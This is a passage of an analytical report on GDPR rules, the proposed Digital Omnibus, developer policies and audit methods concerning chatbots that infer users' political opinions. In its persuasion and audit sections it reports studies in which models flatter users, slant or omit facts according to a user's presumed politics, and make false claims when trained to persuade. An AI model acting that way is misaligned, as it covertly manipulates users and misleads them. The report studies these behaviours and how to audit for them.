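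The judge did not rule on OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. PPC Land cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who point out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. OpenAI's win therefore does not establish that its training was lawful.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as one fine and zero survivors. That tally omits the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. That case was also about legal basis, transparency and age checks. Neither decision helps a provider decide whether its memory feature may legally store a guess about someone's politics.

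### Where a complaint about ChatGPT would go

If Lena complained to her local data protection authority in Germany that ChatGPT had stored such a guess, the case would normally go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The German authority could comment on the Irish draft decision and object to it, but it couldn't fine OpenAI by itself. The French authority made such an objection when the Belgian authority proposed not to fine EU DisinfoLab.

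The Rome court listed the exceptions that allow a national authority to act: the case affects people only in its own country, the lead authority declines the case, or people's rights need urgent protection. The urgency exception could matter in the weeks before an election, when waiting a year for a decision would be too long. But urgent measures are provisional and last three months at most.

Having one lead authority protects companies from contradictory orders from different countries. It also makes the Irish authority's priorities decisive for most of the market, since most large American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, according to noyb's *AI* (2026). The Rome ruling lets a company change its regulator in the middle of a case by opening an office. A company without such an office can still face each national authority separately. In early 2025 the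 Garante restricted two Chinese companies' processing of Italian users' data through the chatbot DeepSeek, according to its review of that year (Garante Privacy, 2026).

### What the authorities have said jointly

The European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. It published a report in May 2024. Privacy-Web's *Rapport EDPB over het werk van de ChatGPT taskforce* (2024) describes the report's views as preliminary and not prejudging any national case. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, the taskforce assessed the collection of training data, its preparation and the training separately from users' prompts, ChatGPT's answers and the reuse of prompts for training. A provider with a good legal argument for processing its training data therefore still needs one for processing a user's conversation.

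OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they typed, but the taskforce didn't accept that this relieved OpenAI of its own duties. In a passage quoted by DailyAI, the taskforce wrote that if a company offers a chatbot to the public, "it should be assumed that individuals will sooner or later input personal ...". It also said that OpenAI bears the burden of proving that safeguards work.

The taskforce was considering prompts that end up in a model and reach other users, not memory. But by the same reasoning, OpenAI's advice to use a temporary chat for sensitive matters doesn't transfer the company's legal duties to its users.

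In December 2024 the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the Irish authority's request. The opinion covers when a model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interests can justify training and using one, and what follows if the developer trained it unlawfully. The Board expressly excluded special-category data and profiling, the two subjects most relevant to political inference. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticises the opinion for leaving national authorities too much discretion.

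The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drafted its own guidelines on language models, but they would not bind companies. The modernised version of its data protection treaty, Convention 108, protects data "for the information they reveal" about political opinions, among other things. A strict authority could read that phrase as covering deductions. A company could answer that "for" refers to the reason for processing the data, which would bring back the purpose test that the Court of Justice rejected for the GDPR.

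### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

A chatbot's weights are the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that stay the same in every conversation. When asked which party a well-known politician belongs to, a chatbot usually answers correctly. Whether its weights therefore contain personal data about the politician is disputed.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. It said training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships among them, so the model contains no record about a particular person that anyone could look up. On this view, storing a model isn't processing personal data, and people can't demand that a company delete information about them from the model's weights.

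The opposing argument is that a model contains personal data if people can extract it. Researchers have made language models reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including names and contact details. A compressed file stores text even though it contains no readable sentences. Similarly, if a simple question retrieves a fact about a named person, it seems unimportant that nobody can say which number in the model stores it.

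The Board took a middle position in its opinion, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to check this case by case. The EU's legislators seem to assume that a model's weights can contain personal data. Recital 30 of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) describes personal data as sometimes "retained" in a model, and recital 33 mentions sensitive data that a model has "memorised".

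If weights contain personal data, anyone who downloads an open-weight model may be receiving data about thousands of people, and a request for erasure could in theory require the developer to retrain the model.

It matters much less for Lena. Unless the provider trained the model on her chats, its weights hold nothing about her, only general patterns comparable to Austrian Post's group averages.

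Her messages, however, are personal data because they come from an identifiable user, and so is any memory entry about her. An answer tailored to her presumed opinion can also be personal data, because the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* that information can relate to a person through its effect. Even the Hamburg authority accepts that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A provider that won the argument about weights would still have to comply with the GDPR when processing this data.

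### The Digital Omnibus, from the leak to the Council's position

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. A draft that leaked in early November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait of a specific person. This would have undone much of the Court's case law. The name of a man's partner would no longer have counted as data about his sexual orientation, and Lena's questions about cargo bikes would have fallen outside Article 9, however much a model could deduce from them. It is less clear whether Article 9 would have covered a stored guess such as "probably votes Green". The guess names an opinion directly, but a company could have argued that a guess doesn't reveal anything.

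The Commission dropped the idea before it published its proposal later that month. It kept two other changes on AI. A new Article 9(2)(k) would conditionally lift the ban on processing special-category data to develop and operate AI. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests, the flexible basis in Article 6, when they process personal data for AI.

The Council, which represents the member states, rewrote both several times. Barczentewicz describes its draft of 21 May 2026. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article by the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a German-led group of governments then had the item removed from the June agenda because they wanted more time. The member states agreed on a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) summarises that position, set out in document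 ST 14756/26, in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for sensitive data | Development and operation of AI, under conditions | Incidental and residual data only | Incidental remnants in training data only |
| Data from users' prompts | Not excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Legitimate interests for AI | Article 88c | Explanatory recital only | Article 88bis |
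| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary right | Ordinary right |

The changes to Article 88c show how unsettled the package is. In May the article had been reduced to a non-binding recital. By October it was an article again, but without the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered in return.

### Would the exception cover a guess about Lena's politics?

Under the February 2026 draft, which is close to the Commission's proposal on this point, a controller must take measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data. If it still finds sensitive data in its training data or in the AI system, it must remove that data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the controller must keep the data from "being used to produce outputs" and from reaching third parties. Under Recital 33, the exception does not apply if the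 controller needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

The proposed change is meant to cover forum posts in which people name their party. The developer collects these posts for their text, not to learn anyone's party membership, and can't find every such post among billions of pages.

The exception also covers the "operation" of AI. A chatbot provider could therefore argue that the ban shouldn't apply to what the model infers about Lena while answering her, because the inference is an unwanted by-product. This is at least plausible for an inference that the model forms but doesn't use. However, the recital describes sensitive data left over in datasets or retained in the system, which doesn't fit activations that disappear once the model finishes its reply. And if those activations aren't special-category data, the provider doesn't need an exception.

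The argument fails once the inference changes an answer. A podcast list chosen to suit Lena's presumed politics is an output, and the controller is supposed to protect sensitive data from being used to produce outputs. A provider that deliberately tailored answers to users' politics would need the data for that purpose. Under recital 33, it would then have to rely on one of the existing exceptions, which in practice means explicit consent.

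A provider can search for a saved note such as "leans conservative" and quickly delete it, so it couldn't claim that removing the note would take disproportionate effort. If it identifies the note and keeps it, it loses the exception.

The weak point is the word "identifies", because the controller must remove data only once it knows about them. A company that never examines its memory files or tests how its model treats different users might therefore never have to remove anything. The separate duty to avoid processing sensitive data limits this somewhat, but a regulator would have to show that the company's measures were inadequate, which is harder than showing that it failed to delete a label.

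The Council's May draft would have settled most of these questions. According to Barczentewicz, it expressly excluded data collected through prompts while a system is in use from the exception, and required controllers to document what they did. Lena's messages were collected through prompts, as was nearly everything in a memory file. If a provider argued that it had inferred her politics rather than collected them through a prompt, an authority would probably reject the argument, because the inference rests entirely on data outside the exception.

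Cornelißen describes the October position as covering sensitive data left in training data incidentally, and doesn't mention prompts. On that description, the exception wouldn't cover Lena's current conversation even without the prompt exclusion. The exclusion would still matter if the provider later trained a new model on her chats, because they would then be training data. Without it, the provider could treat any political content in millions of private conversations as incidental.

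The exception would probably not let a chatbot use or store a political inference in any of these versions, but it might allow the model to form one. It would not help the consultancy that sorts a town by likely vote, because the consultancy is deliberately seeking people's political opinions.

### What legitimate interests and pseudonyms would change

noyb takes a much darker view of Article 88bis. It argues that processing personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful automatically, and Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Cornelißen reads the article as leaving the usual balancing test in place, because that test is part of the legitimate-interests basis to which it refers. This is the more natural reading, though companies would certainly cite the new article as a sign of which way the balance should tip.

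Article 88bis would change only the legal basis under Article 6. The ban on special-category data would continue to apply, so noyb's claim that companies could do "basically anything" is overstated for political opinions. The article could still affect Lena indirectly, because it would strengthen the provider's case for using the ordinary data from which a model would infer her politics, such as her interest in cargo bikes. The more narrowly courts read "revealing", the more of her history would count as ordinary data and depend on Article 88bis alone.

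The Council rejected the Commission's proposal to change the definition of personal data. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had opposed the change in their joint opinion of February 2026. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In March, the digital rights network EDRi had welcomed the removal of the change from an earlier Council draft (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

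Part of the idea has returned in a new Article 25a. As Cornelißen explains it, data under a pseudonym would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind them. For example, a provider might replace users' names with codes and give their chats to an analytics firm, which estimates each user's politics. If the firm can't tell who the users are, the GDPR might not apply to its estimates until it passes them to someone who can. The codes protect users only as long as identifying them stays difficult, and language models have already matched many pseudonymous profiles to their authors from text alone.

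### The case for the exception, and the objections

The best argument for an exception comes from the Court's ruling in the Meta case that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed collection of data under Article 9. Any large collection of web pages contains somebody's party membership, so a strict reading would in practice forbid training a general language model on the open web. No authority seems willing to enforce such a ban. Barczentewicz calls incidental collection of sensitive data effectively unavoidable and argues that legislators, not regulators, should settle the question.

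The exception could even make things better for people whose opinions appear in training data. Developers now rely on contested arguments and do more or less what they think is enough. The new rule would give them specific duties to avoid, delete or block the data.

A separate reform of the AI Act, in force since July 2026, lets companies deliberately use sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems where this is strictly necessary. Barczentewicz also points out that this is inconsistent, because there is still no similar rule for sensitive data that happen to be in a training set.

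In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, Latvia's government objected that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality. A company could keep a sensitive record because it runs a language model on it, while a company storing the same record in an ordinary database would have to delete it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, considers the existing exceptions sufficient. That view is hard to reconcile with the Meta ruling, unless the Chamber thinks developers should stop training on unfiltered web text.

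The complaint about procedure is better founded. The Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), a note dated 1 June, records that many governments had repeatedly criticised the lack of an impact assessment, especially for the GDPR amendments. Nobody has published an official estimate of how much sensitive data the exception would cover, or of how well developers can find and remove it. Lawyers who want to make AI training easier have also criticised the proposals. White cites an article by Lokke Moerel, who had argued for treating chatbot providers more like search engines but thinks the Commission's proposals create more problems than they solve.

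For political inference, the wording of an exception matters more than whether one exists. An exception limited to training data would leave Lena about as well protected as she is today. If it extended to the "operation" of AI and didn't exclude prompts, every provider accused of profiling its users could raise it as a new defence.

### What Parliament still has to decide

Parliament has not adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text with the Commission. National leaders had wanted agreement by the end of 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's main objections were about trade secrets and cookie rules, so its vote is weak evidence of its view on the AI provisions.

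In Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility. Their lead negotiators are Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, respectively. Kaljurand warned at a hearing in January 2026 that special permission for AI to process sensitive data would end the GDPR's technological neutrality. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league appealed to them in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification. Until the two institutions agree, Article 9 applies to chatbots without any exception for AI.

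## Whether models should refrain from political inferences

Article 9 determines when a provider needs a user's consent, but not how a model should answer someone whose politics it can guess. Developers decide that themselves, in documents they can change at any time.

### What developers' own rules restrict

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. The latest version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has a new part on memories, past conversations and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit of a remembered detail against the risk that the detail is outdated, misunderstood or wrong for the audience.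 It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, avoid treating a one-off request as a lasting preference, and ask or state its assumption when a matter is sensitive.

These rules mostly restrict using inferences and, to a lesser extent, storing them. It is less clear how they apply to politics. KIberblick relays an example in which a user has told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. Few people would disagree with that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't help with difficult cases. One difficult case is whether Lena's interest in cargo bikes should affect what she reads about fuel taxes.

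Under the new guidance, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should also work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally where possible. KIberblick reports that the model should answer fully and correctly if a user asks how it used her context. But a user who sees no sign of personalization has little reason to ask.

Some older commitments are firmer. OpenAI promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) that personalization in ChatGPT would never override any rule above the level of "guideline", the weakest of five levels of authority. Mowshowitz reports that the section with this promise hasn't changed. However, contextual cues alone can override a guideline, and OpenAI lists "user history" among them. OpenAI only encourages businesses that build on its models to make the same promise, so a newspaper that pays to use a model on its website doesn't have to make it.

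OpenAI has separate rules for the advertising it announced in January 2026 for ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription in the United States. It doesn't place advertisements near conversations about politics, currently accepts no political advertising, and says advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. These rules restrict using political information for advertising and sharing it with advertisers. But they depend on the topic of the conversation, and Lena's question about cargo bikes isn't political. If she has personalized advertising switched on, OpenAI can also choose advertisements using signals from her other activity in ChatGPT.

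The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) questions whether such voluntary safeguards will last once advertising becomes central to OpenAI's business. The word "currently" in the rule on political advertising leaves room for a change.

In its privacy policy for the "rest of the world", OpenAI states that it doesn't process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded this version in March 2026. The clause covers inferences drawn from sensitive data, but not sensitive conclusions drawn from harmless data, as in Lena's case. Its wording also resembles California's privacy law, which doesn't count political opinions as sensitive.

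Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can draw on a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history. Google writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". This could mean that Gemini should avoid forming such conclusions at all. More plausibly, it means that Gemini shouldn't mention them or act on them unless the user raises the subject. Health is the only example given, so users can't tell whether politics is included. This matters because a YouTube history can contain years of political videos.

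On 16 December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to select advertisements and other content. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for hiking boots and can't opt out (MacRumors, 2025). Ars Technica's *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads* reports that Meta said it won't use conversations about political views to target advertisements. The rollout initially left out the EU, the UK and South Korea, according to EMARKETER.

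Meta's assurance restricts only how information is used, and only for advertising. Like OpenAI's rule, it applies depending on the topic of the conversation. US campaigns had already shown how little topic-based limits achieve when they used harmless-looking criteria on Facebook in 2022.

Anthropic's usage policy mainly covers what customers do with Claude, so it matters most when someone asks for a profile of another person. In January 2026, the company published a "constitution" for Claude's own conduct. Under it, influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. Leaving out the drawbacks of a tax, without saying so, because the reader seems to be a Green voter would fail that test. The constitution relies more on the model's judgment than OpenAI's rules do, so it covers unforeseen cases but makes Claude's behavior harder for users to predict.

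### One tax question under four rules

Suppose the German government proposes to raise the tax on fuel by 20 cents a litre and pay every adult €150 a year from the proceeds. Lena has already asked the chatbot for help with a banner for a climate march and a letter opposing a new motorway, so her political leanings are now fairly clear. She asks how the proposal would affect her.

Most of the answer is arithmetic. Lena sold her car and drives about 1,500 kilometres a year in shared ones. At 7 litres per 100 kilometres, she uses 105 litres. If the car-sharing company passes on the tax, she pays €21 more and gains €129 overall. Her neighbour drives a diesel pick-up 20,000 kilometres a year at 9 litres per 100 kilometres. He uses 1,800 litres, pays €360 more and loses €210 overall.

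The two answers should differ, because the proposal affects the two people differently. Political tailoring would appear in the rest of each answer. The chatbot might mention lower emissions to Lena and the burden on rural commuters to her neighbour, or call the same payment "compensation" in one answer and a "handout" in the other.

The strictest rule would forbid the model from inferring users' politics at all. But the chatbot needs to use the fact that Lena has no car, which also hints at how she votes, and removing every such hint would make its answer worse. Current methods can't remove only the political conclusion from the model's activations. Partisan text remained after Tam's ablation, and stereotyped answers became more common when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards "no information" about a user.

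A model also cannot interpret ordinary speech without some idea of the speaker's views. For example, it has to infer whom a user means by "those clowns" in "will those clowns really pass it?", and whether a user who calls a proposal "another stroke of genius from the ministry" is being sarcastic.

A developer could adopt a weaker rule that only forbids the model to write down inferences about a user's politics, including in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This would keep readable labels out of the company's logs. But a model trained never to write "probably a Green voter" might still act on that assumption, and investigators would lose the easiest way to detect it.

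Under a rule against using the inference, the model would still do the arithmetic but would not slant its answer based on Lena's presumed views. Someone with Lena's driving habits but conservative views should get the same answer as she does. The rule also excludes well-meant corrections, such as giving Lena extra arguments against the tax because she presumably hasn't heard them.

Facts about a user can be hard to separate from political clues. Lena asked about a climate march, so a chatbot that begins with emissions may just be responding to that interest. A workable test is to let a fact change only the parts of the answer that depend on it. Whether Lena owns a car affects what she would pay under the tax, but not what a nurse who commutes from a village would pay. Lena can still say that she is a Green member and wants arguments for her local branch, and the chatbot can then follow her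 request without inferring anything.

A rule against storing users' political opinions would let the chatbot slant its answer tonight but keep a political label out of Lena's memory file, so it would have to start afresh next week. But the rule would also have to cover the old chats about the banner and the motorway letter, and Article 9 doesn't make an exception for brief use. The rule makes most sense for opinions that users state for a particular task, such as the speech for the local branch. OpenAI's instruction not to treat one-off requests as lasting preferences has a similar effect.

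The remaining option, and the closest to the GDPR, is to use or store the inference only with explicit consent. A setting could ask users whether the service may infer their political opinions and adapt answers to them. Lena could let the chatbot remember that she has no car but refuse political inferences. A general agreement to personalization wouldn't be enough. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that ChatGPT users can decline personalized advertisements when asked. But accepting them isn't explicit consent to a political profile.

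If the provider asks for consent only from users whose politics the model has already inferred, the request itself reveals the inference. The provider would have to ask everyone, or leave the feature off until a user looks for it. Lena also can't judge what she is agreeing to unless she can see the model's conclusion, for example on a dashboard like the one Chen and colleagues built. And her consent wouldn't cover her brother, whose opinions she may mention.

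| Does the rule prevent this? | Never form | Never use | Never store | Only with explicit consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer slanted to suit Lena's presumed politics | Yes | Yes | No | Unless she agrees |
| A saved political label that leaks or that a court demands | Yes | No | Yes | Unless she agrees |
| Someone else inferring her politics from her saved chats | No | No | No | No |

The first column assumes that a rule against forming political inferences could work, which is doubtful. Rules against using and storing them each cover cases the other misses, so a provider would do best to adopt both and make exceptions only for users who explicitly agree. Whether outsiders could verify that the provider follows these rules is a separate problem.

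### Privacy, mistakes and access by others

Some people object to the inference itself, regardless of how it is used, and several people who tried the dashboard were uncomfortable with it. Arguably, an inference that nobody records does little harm, like a shop assistant's impression of a customer. This argument is good for activations that vanish after each reply, but much weaker for a service that combines a year of conversations, because the service retains more about a user than a shop assistant would remember about a customer.

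Models can also infer the wrong opinions, which is another reason for restraint. Lena may have ordered the vegan lasagne for guests and joined the climate march to please a friend. Defenders of tailoring can reply that models will make fewer mistakes with more data about each user, and that users can correct the rest. But users can correct only the mistakes they see, and more data of the same kind doesn't make people who are untypical of their party easier to classify. Where accuracy does improve, the objection about errors weakens, but the inferences become a greater threat to privacy.

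Governments and employers may also gain access to users' chats. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that its users had deleted. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but for several months OpenAI kept chats that users expected it to delete. Employers that provide chatbot accounts can often read what their staff type into them.

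Banning political labels would protect users only slightly, because whoever obtains the chats can have another model label them in minutes. Labels do make abuse easier, since an official can search for every user labelled "probably votes Green" without processing any conversations. But deleting old chats protects users better than deleting labels, and a provider that keeps every chat offers little protection by promising not to infer users' politics.

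### Whether knowing a person's politics makes a model more persuasive

Experiments published in 2025 give less support than one might expect to the fear that a model could use its knowledge of someone's beliefs to choose the arguments most likely to change their mind.

The best-known evidence in its favour comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). In the study, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, its advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

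However, the 81% figure compares GPT-4 with people, not with GPT-4 lacking the details. One result was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't establish that the details had an effect, because the gap between the results could still be due to chance.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalization increased the average change in people's opinions by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models changed people's opinions mainly by making many factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

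Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (2025). Messages written for a particular reader changed attitudes, but hardly more than one generic message did. A developer worried about political manipulation should therefore probably first examine how it trains its models to argue and whether their claims are true.

Political profiles could still be harmful despite these results. The models in the experiments had only a few facts about each person and one short conversation, whereas a chatbot with memory has far more material and can return to a subject over months. The models tested were also older than those people use today. Even small effects can matter if a service reaches millions of voters before a close election.

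More importantly, all three experiments measured whether people changed their minds. A chatbot that leaves out rural commuters because Lena seems green confirms what she already thinks, so an experiment on persuasion would record no effect. The evidence for this kind of harm is better. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, models left out one side's facts about twice as often when the user's political group was known.

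Lena asked a factual question about her own finances and can't see that the answer is tailored, so her situation differs from that of people who buy a left-wing newspaper knowing its politics. This weakens the reply that people have always chosen newspapers that suit them and that Lena can ask for the other side whenever she likes.

Opponents of strict rules point out that a model can't recognise political persuasion unless it can identify political content. Suppose Lena pastes in a leaflet against the fuel tax from a group with a neutral name. The model can warn her only if it recognises the arguments as those of the oil industry or a party. This is a good reason to let models identify the politics of a text, but they can give every user the same warning about the leaflet without inferring the user's own politics.

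The argument is stronger when the model itself is biased. If a model has slanted its answer to Lena because it assumed she holds green political views, it may have to identify that assumption before it can remove the slant. A rule against forming the inference would forbid this, but a rule against using it should allow it, because the correction only restores the answer Lena would have received without the assumption.

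### What users say they want

Refusing to tailor answers could seem paternalistic, since users may want them tailored. OpenAI's new Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning also applies to tailoring, because a chatbot that adapts to Lena's presumed politics has decided for her what she would like to read.

Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 people in Germany, Britain and the United States for *Public Attitudes towards Algorithmic Personalization and Use of Personal Data Online* (2021). Respondents objected to personalized political campaigning in all three countries, and to personalized news in Germany and Britain. People on the left and right had similar concerns. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents found personalized services more acceptable than the collection of data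 needed to provide them.

Similarly, in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of American adults found it unacceptable for social media companies to use data about people's online activities to show them advertisements from political campaigns.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither covered a chatbot that adapts its explanation of a tax. OpenAI has since collected people's views on how its models should behave. Their rankings of answers agreed with rankings based on its Model Spec about 80% of the time, and political content was one of the areas of disagreement. The exercise covered what a model should say, but not whether it should vary its answers between users.

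People may also choose something different from what they say they want in surveys. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Participants gave higher ratings to answers that took their side, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If people respond to political answers the same way, a company that follows its users' ratings will drift towards tailoring answers to their politics, even though many users reject this in surveys. Asking for explicit consent is a fairer way to find out what users want, as long as the provider explains that those who agree may hear less from the other side.

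### Asking a model to profile someone else

Any inference about Lena's politics is incidental to answering her question about fuel taxes, whereas the campaign consultancy explicitly asks the model to infer which party each of 50,000 residents supports. The model can't make those inferences and then refrain from using them unless it refuses the request. The residents also can't consent, because they aren't in the conversation.

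Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits customers from using Claude to infer political opinions from biometric data. Like the matching ban in the AI Act, this clause does not cover text. The policy also prohibits tracking people without consent by monitoring their online activities, even through data collected earlier, and compiling dossiers to harass or surveil someone. These clauses restrict forming and storing inferences. Another restricts sharing them by limiting the sale and disclosure of profiles compiled from several sources without people's knowledge. Anthropic's guidance on agents, archived in December 2025, more directly prohibits using them to create profiles based on people's "sensitive characteristics".

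The consultancy's project would have been an easier case under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which prohibited uses that "involve voter and campaign targeting", as Anthropic explained at the time. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, has a section on elections that bans deception and voter suppression but doesn't mention targeting. Anthropic could still object under the clause on tracking, though the consultancy would answer that reading public posts once isn't tracking. The policy allows aggregated analysis, so a campaign may ask what people in the town are worried about, provided the result doesn't single anyone out.

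A landlord who has Claude rank applicants must, under Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses, have a qualified person review the recommendation and tell the applicants that AI was involved. The policy's ban on discrimination doesn't name political opinion, although its list of attributes is open-ended. Human review wouldn't help an applicant whom Claude had identified as a Green voter if the reviewer shared the landlord's prejudices.

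Governments can do the most damage with such inferences. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. OpenAI's red-line principles exclude using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. There may be good reasons for this in intelligence work, but residents can't learn from the public policy what their own government may do with Claude.

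A model should be able to explain how a senator voted or which side an 1848 pamphleteer was on, because one that refused every question about someone else's politics would be of little use to journalists and historians. If a user pastes in a private person's post that reads "I vote Green", the model can repeat that too. The case for refusing is strongest when a user wants a guess about a named private person from material that doesn't state a political opinion. For example, if a man is nervous about meeting his future brother-in-law, a model could advise him on keeping a family dinner peaceful without guessing how the brother-in-law votes.

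Refusals would not stop a determined user. The consultancy can download an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, and instruct it to label everyone in the town by political opinion. But the landlord and the curious relative are unlikely to go to that trouble, so refusals would still prevent a good deal of casual profiling. To stop the consultancy, data protection authorities would have to enforce Article 9 directly, as they did against Austrian Post.

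## How restraint could be tested

A user sees only the answers that their own account gets, so they can't tell whether a provider keeps its promises about political inferences. An outside tester can check a promise not to use such inferences by comparing the answers that different users get, a promise not to store them by requesting the data the service has saved, and a promise not to form them by examining the model's activations.

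### How a paired audit works

An auditor can check a provider's claim that its chatbot doesn't slant answers to suit users' presumed politics by writing pairs of chat histories and comparing the chatbot's answers. In one history, a user like Lena asks for a vegan lasagne and help with a banner for a climate march. In the other, a user asks for roast pork and a banner for a protest against a wind farm. Everything else stays the same, including the town, the tone and the number of kilometres each user drives, because some differences would justify different answers. If only the second user drove a diesel pick-up, for example, the chatbot should answer the two differently about a fuel tax. The auditor needs many pairs with different clues, since a difference within one pair might be a response to a particular detail, such as the food, rather than to the user's presumed politics.

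The auditor then puts each history into a new account and checks what the memory feature has saved. This step can fail, as it did when Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried it and ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's views more readily than the Republican user's.

Next, the auditor asks the chatbot identical questions from both accounts, each in a new chat, and repeats every question many times because the answers vary even when nothing else changes. The auditor randomizes the order of the questions so that a software update halfway through doesn't affect one account more than the other. Finally, the auditor trains a classifier on some pairs of histories to predict, from each answer alone, which kind of user received it, and tests it on other pairs.

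An audit should compare the two users with each other, not just with an anonymous user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Americans divide by party. With no information about who was asking, the models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. One likely reason is that the models already treated the anonymous person as left-leaning. On the most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75% of the time. An audit that compared Lena only with an anonymous user might therefore find little tailoring, even if her conservative neighbour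 got very different answers.

### What 1,000 answers can show

If the history makes no difference, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. Its score still varies by chance. For n independent answers, the 95% margin around 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 1,000 answers, 500 from each side, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0158, or about 3 percentage points. A score of 52% would be compatible with guessing, while 55% would be good evidence that the answers depend on the history. With 100 answers the margin is almost 10 points, and narrowing it to 1 point would take about 9,600 answers.

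A score of 55% can reflect a harmful difference in the chatbot's answers. Suppose the chatbot omits rural commuters from 10% of its answers to Lena and from none of its answers to her double, and the answers are otherwise indistinguishable. The best possible classifier would attribute every answer with the omission to Lena and every other answer to her double. It would be right about 10% of Lena's answers and 100% of her double's, an average of 55%.

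If the omission occurred in only 5% of Lena's answers, the classifier could score at most 52.5%, which is within the margin. Counting would still reveal the omission, because 25 cases in 500 answers on one side and none in 500 on the other could hardly be chance. The auditor should therefore decide in advance what to count, such as omitted arguments, loaded words and cited sources. The classifier is useful mainly for finding differences that nobody thought to count.

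The formula also assumes the answers are independent, but answers from the same account tend to resemble each other. Suppose 100 accounts supply ten answers each, and the classifier's successes within an account have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1), and the margin grows from 3.1 to 4.3 points.

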